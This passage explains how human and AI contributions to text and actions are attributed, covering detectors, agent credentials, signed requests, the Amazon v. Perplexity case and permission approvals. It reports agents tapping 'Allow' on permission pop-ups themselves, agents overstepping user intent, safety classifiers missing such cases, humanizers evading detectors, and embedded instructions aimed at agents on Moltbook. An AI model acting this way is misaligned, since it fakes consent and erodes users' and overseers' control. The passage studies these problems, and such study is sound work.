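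Detectors can also label joint work as entirely AI-made. When a model expanded the main points of human reviews into full reviews, Pangram labeled 93% of the results "AI" and only 6% "mixed". Saha and colleagues therefore doubt Pangram's public estimate that AI had fully generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

Services called humanizers rewrite text to get past detectors. Using one to avoid a false accusation can make that accusation more likely. When Saha and colleagues ran polished human reviews through a humanizer, the share that GPTZero labeled "AI" rose from 3% to 66%.

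Human edits tend to lower the score a detector gives AI text. In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of AI editing on AI texts before and after people revised them. The score fell in 97% of cases when professional writers edited the text, but in only 67% in another collection edited by experts. It also fell, though by less, in passages that nobody had changed, so a passage's score partly reflects the text around it.

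### Estimating how much the AI changed, and where

Scoring how much AI edited a text avoids some of the problems of labeling it human or AI. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) had AI systems edit human texts, measured how much each edited version differed from the original, and trained a model to predict that difference from the edited version alone. Pangram 3.0, which Saha and colleagues tested on the peer reviews, is a commercial version of EditLens.

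EditLens gives one score for a whole text, while MixDetect, Bao and colleagues' detector, estimates whether AI editing affected each word and, if so, how much. Averaging these estimates over the text gives the scope Q (the share of affected words) and the intensity M (how much those words changed, from 0 to 1). The overall amount of editing is S = QM. If a model lightly changes half of the words, with an intensity of 0.2, S is 0.1. If it adds entirely new words that make up a tenth of the text, S is also 0.1, but Q and M distinguish these two very different kinds of editing.

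MixDetect's AUC for identifying edited words was 0.885. It also distinguished AI editing from ordinary revision. In 86 sets of texts, the average S was 0.011 both before and after people revised their own drafts, but 0.594 for versions that an AI system had edited. But MixDetect can't mark words that the model deleted, because the finished text no longer contains them.

Finding the boundaries between human and AI passages is harder. Early studies used texts that began with human writing and switched once to a model's continuation, but real documents can switch many times. In *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the points in a text where the typical level of a detector's scores changes. They also developed versions of the method that allow for some scores being noisier than others.

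This approach should work best when the passages are long. If the developer's release note contained the model's 400 tokens in one block, a change-point method would have many scores on each side of the boundary. If human and AI sentences alternated, it would have only one noisy score for each passage. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study of 1,445 jointly written texts in which the best method's agreement with the true boundaries was only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In almost half of the texts, passages by a single author averaged three sentences or fewer. The paper also cites a study in which methods based on token probabilities had an average F1 of 0.462 when labeling individual words.

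In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe RACE, a detector that sorts texts into four groups by whether a person or a model created them and whether a person or a model edited them. It looks for signs of the creator in how the parts of the argument fit together, and for signs of the editor in the style of individual clauses. RACE did better than the 12 detectors they compared it with. Its labels would distinguish a draft that the developer wrote and Claude rewrote from a note that Claude wrote and she revised, which Claude's watermark can't do.

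### Who contributed the idea

Even if a detector correctly identifies whether a person or a model wrote a sentence, the idea may have come from the other. A reviewer might notice that a paper lacks an important comparison and have a model phrase the criticism. Another reviewer might have a model find the problem and then describe it in their own words.

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, tried to attribute the insight in each sentence of a peer review (its observation, criticism or recommendation) separately from its wording. They collected 12,660 human reviews of 4,057 papers and created three kinds of AI-assisted review, in which a model reworded the human review, expanded a few of the reviewer's criticisms into a full review, or read the paper and wrote the review itself.

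For the first two kinds, GPT-4o compared each sentence with what the human had supplied. It labeled the sentence's insight "human" if it followed fully from that material, "hybrid" if it followed partly and "AI" if it didn't follow at all. In reviews that GPT-4o had reworded, 91% of the insights were human and about 6% were AI. In reviews that it had expanded from the reviewer's points, 27% were human and 69% were hybrid. Both kinds of review contain AI wording throughout, so even a perfect detector of AI wording couldn't distinguish the human insights from the hybrid or AI ones.

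Zou and colleagues then trained a detector to predict the three labels. Its F1 was above 0.9 on the original sentences but fell to 0.66–0.68 after GPT-4o rewrote the AI-worded sentences as short, plain statements, so much of the original success came from style. Even the lower score may be too high, because the researchers did not simplify the original human reviews. A detector could learn to treat unsimplified language as a sign of a human idea.

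The sources of the ideas may explain some of the remaining signal. GPT-4o classified 83% of the AI insights as either generic criticisms that could apply to many papers or points the paper already made, compared with 40% of the human insights. People more often used outside knowledge, such as earlier research (28%, compared with 3% for AI), or their own judgment. A human reviewer's generic criticism could therefore look AI-generated.

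The detector also relied heavily on neighboring sentences. In one test, it scored 0.96 when the sentences before and after came from the same kind of source, but only 0.53 when they came from different kinds. It is therefore least reliable where a review switches between human and AI ideas, which is where such a detector would be most useful.

### How similar human and AI text can become

Better detectors can't remove every error, because a person and a model can write the same text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a limit on detector performance based on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of possible texts, between the chance that a model's text belongs to the set and the chance that a person's does. It is 0 if people and models write every text equally often, and 1 if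 they never write the same text.

The texts that a detector flags form one such set. Its detection rate for AI text therefore can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Its AUC has a limit too:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, as *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) sets out.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Lowest possible error rate | Most AI texts caught with 1% false positives |
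|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% | 11% |

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to judge, as when deciding whether a bot runs a social media account. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a model's posts and 45% of people's. A guess based on one post would be wrong 45% of the time, but the error rate would fall to about 16% with 100 posts from the same account and about 2% with 400. A longer text can help in the same way, because it contains more sentences to measure.

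This reply is weaker when authorship is mixed. If a model wrote only a fifth of the account's posts, the phrase would appear in 47% of all the posts. The difference from human writing would be a fifth as large as if the model had written every post, so a detector would need about 25 times as many posts to reach the same confidence.

The errors also have to be largely independent. The position paper track of NeurIPS 2026, another machine learning conference, rejected 178 submissions for heavy AI use, based on the share of each paper's passages that Pangram flagged. If Pangram wrongly flags 3% of polished passages and those errors are independent, it would almost never flag half of a polished paper. But Saha and colleagues point out that an author whose style resembles a model's could trigger the same error in passage after passage, so one can't assume the errors cancel out. The organizers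 also considered authors' declarations of AI use and patterns in their submissions.

The theorem doesn't show how close today's models are to the limit. Sadasivan and colleagues found that their estimates of TV fell as language models became more advanced, and *Uncertainty in Authorship* argues that detection will work only until models imitate human writing closely enough. Yet Pangram's results on peer reviews from 2026 show that unedited AI text can still be easy to recognize. One possible reason is that companies train chatbots to give answers people rate highly, which isn't the same as imitating how people write. The Reuters Institute reports that text from models without this extra training can evade Pangram more easily.

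### Ordering material for review, or accusing someone

A score can help a reviewer decide what to check first, even when most flags are wrong. In the commit study, a reviewer with time for only ten of every 1,000 commits would find about three agent commits among the ten with the highest scores. Ten chosen at random would contain fewer than one on average. If the reviewer is looking for bugs, a false flag wastes only a few minutes.

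Scores can also help estimate how much AI-made material a large collection contains. In the table of 1,000 commits, the detector flagged 8.8%, but anyone who knows that it catches 49.7% of agent commits and wrongly flags 6.3% of human ones can work backward to the true share:

(8.8% − 6.3%) / (49.7% − 6.3%) ≈ 6%

The calculation doesn't identify which commits the agents made. It also needs accurate error rates for that particular collection. If the detector really flagged 5% of the human commits, the estimate would be 8.5%.

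The average over a collection is little help in judging an accusation against one person. Suppose a conference allows polishing and receives 1,000 reviews, of which 300 are human reviews polished by AI. At the rates Saha and colleagues measured, Pangram would label about nine of these "AI". If another 100 reviews were fully AI-written, Pangram would catch 98 of them, and most accusations would be right. If only ten were fully AI-written, nearly half of the accused reviewers would have followed the rules. A review's score would look the same in both cases, and the organizers usually wouldn't know how many reviews were fully AI-written.

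A low score also doesn't prove that a human wrote the text. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, an outlet that covers digital deception, found that Pangram was more likely to mistake AI text for human writing if the text rhymed, repeated itself or used archaic language. With these weaknesses in mind, he then had it check 588 AI texts, and it labeled 86% of them human. He told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is probably reliable for large collections but that he is "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases.

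Mantzarlis suggests that an editor who suspects a reporter of using AI treat detectors as only one part of the investigation. The editor can also compare the article with the reporter's earlier work, discuss how they wrote it and ask for the document's history. Bao and colleagues likewise warn against using MixDetect alone to decide cases of misconduct. ProudlyHuman, which certifies work as human-made, uses several detectors and sends unclear cases to a human reviewer. If a text fails, ProudlyHuman tells the applicant only that it couldn't confirm human authorship, and the applicant can appeal.

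## Identifying who carried out an action

A text detector has only the finished text, but an action such as a payment, web request or database command usually leaves a log entry. The entry shows which account was used, though an AI agent can act through a person's account.

### One log entry, several histories

Suppose the database command in the running example deletes expired login sessions. The agent wrote it, the developer approved it, and the agent ran it through her account. The database's log would contain something like this:

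`14:02:11 account=developer host=dev-laptop DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expires < '2026-12-01'`

The entry would look the same if she had written the command herself, or if she had copied it from a chatbot in her browser and run it by hand. The database checks only that whoever connects has valid credentials, and the agent had hers because she was already logged in when she started it. Agents in the Lean project picked up their developers' Git credentials in the same way.

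When an agent runs a database command under a developer's login, the log wrongly names the developer as the person who ran it. Better credentials can separate the agent's actions from hers. If she copies a command from a chatbot and runs it herself, the log correctly names her but doesn't show who wrote the command. No login system can record that, because the chatbot never connects to the database. The command will look as if she wrote it unless her terminal or the chat provider keeps its own record.

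### A separate account for the agent

The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own account. An administrator creates one called "release-agent", grants it only the rights it needs and gives its key to the agent's software. The administrator also has to keep the agent away from the developer's own credentials, which is harder, because an agent on her laptop can often read the same files she can. The log entry then becomes:

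`14:02:11 account=release-agent host=dev-laptop DELETE FROM sessions …`

A log entry that names only the agent correctly identifies what carried out the action but omits the developer. If six people share the agent, someone has to compare the time of the entry with the agent's session records to find out who was using it. Giving each person a separate agent account solves this problem but creates many more accounts to manage, and an agent that starts helper agents needs even more.

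In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or last only for one task. A fixed identity makes an agent's history easy to follow, while a temporary one ties each action to a particular task.

### Credentials that name both the person and the agent

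OAuth is the standard that lets one application use a person's account in another without receiving their password. The person gives permission, and an authorization server issues an access token, a temporary credential that the application sends with each request. A field in the token called "sub", for subject, usually identifies the person.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to trade one such token for another, and a second field, "act", for the actor. Their standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the person. Under delegation, the token keeps both identities. For the database command, delegation would work like this:

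1. The developer logs in, and the authorization server issues a token that names her.
2. The agent proves its own identity with a separate credential.
3. The agent sends the server both credentials and requests a token for the database.
4. The server checks whether this agent may act for this developer. If so, it issues a signed token with "developer" in the "sub" field and "release-agent" in the "act" field.
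5. The agent presents the new token with its command. The database, or a gateway in front of it, checks the token and logs both names.

`14:02:11 subject=developer actor=release-agent DELETE FROM sessions …`

The entry has both names only if the server fills in "act" and the database logs it. The standard also permits impersonation, so a token without an "act" field doesn't prove that a person carried out the action. Similarly, a commit without a trailer may still be an agent's.

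Many companies identify an agent by its client ID, which identifies the application that registered with the authorization server. McGuinness (2026) explains in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that this doesn't work when several agents share a registration. If a coding platform runs ten agents under one registration, for example, the ID doesn't show which of the ten acted. His draft would name the agent explicitly and add a field for the type of party, so that a program can tell a person from a service account or an AI agent.

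In McGuinness's example, Alice has an agent book a business trip. The request goes from her employer's systems to an outside booking company and then to that company's internal services. Each organization issues its own version of the token. "Sub" stays Alice throughout, while the actor changes from her agent to the booking tool.

When one agent hands work to another, the token nests one "act" field inside the other, with the current actor outermost. If the release agent had passed the command to a specialist database agent, the log could show "database-agent, for release-agent, for developer". But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the earlier names are only informational under the existing standard, which doesn't define how to preserve and check the chain from one exchange to the next. They propose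 six ways to do this. Until services adopt something similar, the names further back in a chain are weaker evidence than the outermost one.

Even a correct pair of names doesn't show that the developer saw this command. If her token lasts an hour and the agent runs 40 commands in that hour, all 40 entries name both of them, including any she knew nothing about. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, partly addresses this by letting a service require her consent when the agent tries to gain access. Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), combines evidence of consent with delegation through several agents.

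### Signed web requests

A website often shares no authorization server with the agents that visit it. Traditionally, a visiting program identifies itself in the user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request. But anyone can put any name there, and an agent running inside an ordinary browser may send the browser's name so that pages display properly.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that agents sign their requests instead. The two engineers work at Cloudflare and Google, and their protocol is widely known as Web Bot Auth. It has four steps:

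1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. For each request, the agent signs at least the name of the site it is contacting, the address of its provider's keys, and the times when the signature was created and will expire.
3. The request carries the signature and the address.
4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. It can then log the address, limit its requests or block it.

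If the developer's database accepted commands over the web, the entry might be:

`14:02:11 account=developer POST /query signed-by=https://agents.example (valid)`

The account is still hers, but the signature reveals that an agent sent the request. A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission for the request. The protocol doesn't authenticate people or describe delegation either. If a provider signs every customer's requests with the same key, the site can identify the provider but not the customer.

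The signature may not even cover the command, because in its minimal form it covers the site's name but not the page, the type of request or the content. Anyone who obtained such a signature could attach it to a different command for the same site until it expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. Encrypted connections make signatures hard to steal, but intermediaries that handle the requests can still see them. To protect the DELETE command, the agent would also have to add and sign a hash of the content. The draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and computing a hash of everything else would slow agents down.

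Signing is voluntary, and Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognize their agents. An unsigned request could come from a person, an old program or an agent whose operator prefers not to identify it.

### Payment mandates

For payments, it also matters whether the customer was present when the agent bought something, which a database log doesn't usually show. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, records this in signed statements called mandates.

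If the customer is present, the agent fills a cart and she signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price, using a key on her own device. If she won't be present, she signs an intent mandate beforehand, which might allow the agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $200 when they go on sale. The bank and the card network receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

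These mandates cover only purchases, but a company could keep the same kind of record for the database command:

`14:02:09 command-hash=7f3a… signed-by=developer human-present=yes`

If the developer had instead told the agent an hour earlier that it could "clean up old sessions", the entry would contain that instruction and "human-present=no". The two entries distinguish approval of one exact command from permission for anything that fits a description, which a pair of names in a token can't do. But "present" means only that she signed at the time, and someone can sign a cart or a command without reading it.

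| Record of the database command | What the log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own session | Developer | The agent |
| Separate account | Agent | The developer |
| Delegated token | Developer and agent | Whether she saw this command |
| Signed web request | Developer's account and the agent's provider | Which agent, and perhaps whether the command is the one it sent |
| Mandate-style record | Developer's signature on this command | Who composed the command |

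If the developer had dictated the DELETE command word for word and the agent had only run it, all five entries would be the same. The schemes identify accounts, agents and permissions, but not who thought of deleting the sessions.

### The standards in late 2026

Token exchange is the only one of the IETF's technical proposals that is a finished standard. A working group backs Web Bot Auth and published its current draft on September 1, 2026. The draft expires on March 5, 2027 unless the group replaces it, because IETF drafts last six months at most.

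The proposals for naming agents in OAuth tokens are at an earlier stage. McGuinness submitted his draft in April as an individual, without a working group's backing, and it was due to expire on November 1 unless he renewed it. The draft from Prasad and colleagues was due to expire a day later. The proposals partly overlap, so a company that gives agents delegated credentials today has to choose its own conventions for some fields, and another company's software may not be able to interpret them.

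NIST has not yet settled on its own advice. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate how agent identification could work. In mid-November, the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still said the project was soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"; the concept paper used "AI".) NIST has released a summary of the responses and now reviews feedback as it arrives, with no fixed deadline.

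### Manual and automated orders in financial markets

Financial exchanges have separated human actions from automated ones for more than a decade. CME Group, which runs large derivatives exchanges in Chicago and New York, requires electronic orders to be flagged as manual or automated. An order is manual if a person enters it directly and the whole order goes to the exchange at that moment. It is automated if a computer generates it or manages how it is sent.

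If a trader decides to buy 1,000 contracts and gives the order to an algorithm that releases it in small pieces over the afternoon, the pieces count as automated, even though a person chose what to buy, how much and when to start. The flag therefore indicates how orders reach the exchange, not who made the decision. An order is harder to classify when a computer proposes it and a trader sends it with one click, a case closer to the developer's database command.

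EU rules require more detail: since January 2018, investment firms have had to send regulators transaction reports with separate fields for the investment decision and the execution. Each field identifies a person or an algorithm within the firm. Firms identify people by a national identifier and each algorithm by a unique code, which they assign and must use consistently. In the example of the 1,000 contracts, if the trader was investing the firm's own money, the report would list her for the decision and the algorithm for the execution.

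When a person and an algorithm both contribute to executing a trade, the firm has to name in a single field whichever had primary responsibility, according to criteria it set beforehand. That field omits the other contributor, but the preset criteria prevent the firm from choosing whom to name after seeing how the trade turns out. A software team that adopted the same rule would have to decide in advance whether approving an agent's command counts as deciding on it.

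Regulators fine firms over these reports. The UK kept the EU's reporting rules when it left, and in January 2025 its Financial Conduct Authority fined the broker Infinox £99,200 for failing to submit 46,053 transaction reports. The case concerned missing reports, not false names in the decision field. Proving that a report is missing is much easier than proving that a trader, rather than her algorithm, was primarily responsible for the reported transaction.

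Flags are easier to enforce on an exchange than on the open web. An exchange knows its members, can reject an order without the right flag and can punish a member who misuses it, whereas a shop's website has to deal with any visitor.

### Recognizing agents by their behavior

If an agent doesn't identify itself, a website can examine how the visitor behaves. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where people and seven browsing agents booked flights, shopped and used a forum. They recorded each visitor's browser fingerprint (technical details about the visitor's software) and behavioral fingerprint (habits such as how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse).

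Wang and colleagues found that browser fingerprints were of limited use when several agents shared the same one. Behavior was far more distinctive and separated the agents from people and from each other. FP-Agent, their classifier trained on these features, detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection found one.

The comparison somewhat favors FP-Agent, because the researchers built it with data from these seven agents, while Cloudflare has to judge every kind of visitor. The commit detectors described earlier did much worse on agents missing from their training data, and FP-Agent could have the same problem whenever a company releases a new browsing agent or changes an old one.

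*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) helps explain where the differences come from. The researchers tracked the mouse every millisecond and counted keystrokes and mouse movements in each session. Agents generally relied on the keyboard more than the mouse. How an agent perceives a page also matters, since some work from screenshots and others from the page's code. When a button appeared only after the mouse moved over a panel, just two agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, clicked it.

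The agent Skyvern used the keyboard and mouse much as a person would. Browser Use sent requests at a fast, steady rate, but its keystrokes and mouse movements varied so much between sessions that they overlapped with those of the agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A site might therefore recognize that a visitor is an agent but be unable to tell which one. An agent's maker could also design it to imitate human habits, just as the typing software imitates human pauses.

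Sessions shared by a human and an AI agent would be harder to attribute. A customer might log in, let an agent compare 30 kettles, then take over to choose one and pay. If the site labels the whole session as human or AI, the label will be wrong for part of it. Judging each minute separately would help, but a few clicks provide much less evidence than an entire visit.

### People behind the accounts on Moltbook

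Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, so the difficulty there is finding the people behind supposedly autonomous accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes a method based on timing. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at regular intervals in a cycle called the heartbeat. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which interrupts the regular pattern.

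To measure how regularly an account posted, the researchers used the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. They took a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous scheduling and one above 1.0 as a sign of human intervention. They left out comments because agents write those in response to others.

An account with gaps of 19, 20, 20 and 21 minutes has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.04. With gaps of 2, 5, 20 and 93 minutes, the CoV is about 1.2, which under this method would suggest that someone had been prompting the agent.

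But an agent doesn't have to post each time it wakes. If it posts with probability p at each heartbeat, independently of what it did before, the CoV of its gaps is:

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at one heartbeat in ten would have a CoV of 0.95, almost at the threshold for human intervention, even if no human had intervened. If it posted more often on certain topics, its CoV could go above 1.0. Conversely, a person who used a timer to post by hand every 20 minutes would look autonomous. The researchers combined timing with other signals, which should catch some of these cases, but timing alone is weak evidence about a single account.

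Maintenance can also disrupt the timing of an agent's activity. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled their own agents to run on Moltbook every 20 minutes for a week. Some sessions failed because of server limits, and the researchers restarted them by hand, occasionally at a different frequency. A timing test could misclassify those restarts as human steering, although they didn't change the agents' instructions.

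A regular posting rhythm doesn't mean that the agent chose its own message. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files in which owners set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Owners may script an agent closely or leave it a lot of freedom. If an owner wrote "praise this cryptocurrency in every post", the agent would do so on a regular schedule without further prompting. Timing shows when a person stepped in, but the most important human decision may have been what to write in the configuration file before the first post.

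Some people bypassed Moltbook's check that accounts belonged to agents. According to *When Agents Talk*, they ran large spam campaigns and wrote posts with embedded instructions for the agents reading them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser, which has an assistant that can shop inside a customer's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts that, in its dispute with Amazon, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

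Amazon sued in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking. A district court ordered the assistant out of Amazon accounts in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on August 4.

The appeal depended on who was "accessing" Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. Its assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. In Rijo's description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

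The judges concluded that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the statute and that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon. They treated Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law the same way. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried about exposing ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent.

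This happens to match what Amazon's log would show, which is a customer's account and browser. But the court was interpreting one word in a statute. It didn't say that the customer had chosen each click, or decide whether an agent must identify itself. The judges limited their ruling to this assistant and the evidence before them, and left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at how much an agent's provider does, since a provider that does enough could count as the one gaining access.

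In the latest ruling, on September 10, the Ninth Circuit left its August decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon has since shifted its argument toward contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon alleges that what Perplexity told the judges did not match the evidence from its own servers.

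Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, complaining that it doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon blocked Muse even though the agent didn't declare its identity, so Amazon must have recognized it in some other way.

Signed requests would make that recognition more reliable but wouldn't settle the dispute. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves partly so that it can block them, which gives companies that make shopping agents a good reason not to sign their agents' requests.

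## What a human approval shows

Delegated credentials leave open whether the developer in the running example agreed to the agent's database command. A record of her approval might look like this:

`14:02:09 user=developer shown="DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expires < '2026-12-01'" answer=allow`

An approval record lists the account, the time and the text on the screen. It doesn't show whether the approver read or understood the command, or whether they could realistically have refused.

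An approval recorded under a person's account may have come from an AI, because agents that operate phones can answer permission pop-ups themselves. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports one set of tests in which four models were working in a calendar app when a pop-up appeared requesting access to the phone's location. The models tapped "Allow" in 38 of 56 trials, and a record of any of those taps would look like the owner's consent.

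The text on the screen may also give the reviewer little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effects (some reports fell into both groups). "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet it runs whatever code the script contains. The developer's DELETE command is easier to read, but the prompt doesn't show whether it will remove 40 rows or four million.

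*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial, so saying no may only bring up a different prompt. The software practitioners in that study described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

### Approval before, during and after the work

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file, so each approval covers one step. But steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the person would have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem.

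A reviewer who approves a finished result, such as a pull request, can see how its parts fit together. But merging a pull request doesn't prove that anyone reviewed it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites repository studies in which many pull requests from agents received no human review.

A person can also grant permission in advance. Copilot's command-line tool and Codex distinguish approval of one action from permission for a whole session or longer. In Claude Code, a user can write an "allow rule" such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python code without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's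 *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises as they use the tool more.

In some modes, software gives the approval. GitHub (2026) lists three permission levels in its March release notes for VS Code: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. In Autopilot, agents approve their own actions and retry after errors until they finish the task. Claude Code's auto mode, which has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August, gives the decision to a separate classifier. The classifier checks shell commands, but not file reads or edits to the project's own files. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

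| Kind of approval | Example | What the person may have seen | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | Allowing the DELETE command | The command | Whether she knew its effect |
| Finished result | Merging the 300-line commit | Every line, or only a summary | Which lines she read |
| In advance | Allowing all Python code | A description of the category | Whether she expected this action |
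| By software | Autopilot or auto mode | Nothing about this action | Whether she would have agreed |

An approval of one action can also be mistaken for approval of another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the project's history. An investigator reading an approval log after an accident could easily make the same mistake.

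### How often people refuse

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which earlier reported 93%. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Measuring attention requires a command that people should refuse, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers rejected six that the classifier would have allowed.

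These rates let us estimate how much a person's approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and people approve 86.4% of those and 97% of the rest. Then 0.89% of the approved commands are dangerous, only slightly less than the original 1%. If the classifier lets through 11% of dangerous commands and 99.6% of harmless ones, the rate it achieved on commands from Anthropic's own employees, the share falls to 0.11%.

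The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a real customer database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that auto mode is safe. But the catch rate would have to be several times higher than 13.6% for a click on "Allow" to be good evidence that someone had checked the command.

Attention also declines as prompts accumulate. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some agent users face hundreds of prompts in a session, and at ten seconds each, 300 prompts would take 50 minutes. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

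Something similar may happen over months of code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers may have become less attentive, but better code would have the same effect. The researchers compared the shift across agents to separate the two explanations, but that comparison can't rule out better code if all the agents improved at once.

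Knowing how long each reviewer spent reading would help, but repositories usually record only the time between the opening of a pull request and its review, which includes the wait before anyone looked at it.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Reviewers say they are stricter when they think an AI wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and asked each of them matching questions about pull requests from people and from AI systems.

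| What reviewers reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve once they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval until they resolve a remaining doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Pause the review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

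If reviewers do this, approving an AI-written change is stronger evidence of understanding than approving a colleague's, because the reviewer has worked through the difficult cases instead of relying on the author's reputation. A second survey supports this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation if it had passed automated tests. For refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, 146 were less willing to accept the AI's version than a person's, and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation, so the true gap is probably smaller.

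Experiments give less reason to trust human approval. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, which is when a second opinion would have been most useful. In an earlier experiment with 47 participants, those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, so an approver's confidence isn't good evidence either.

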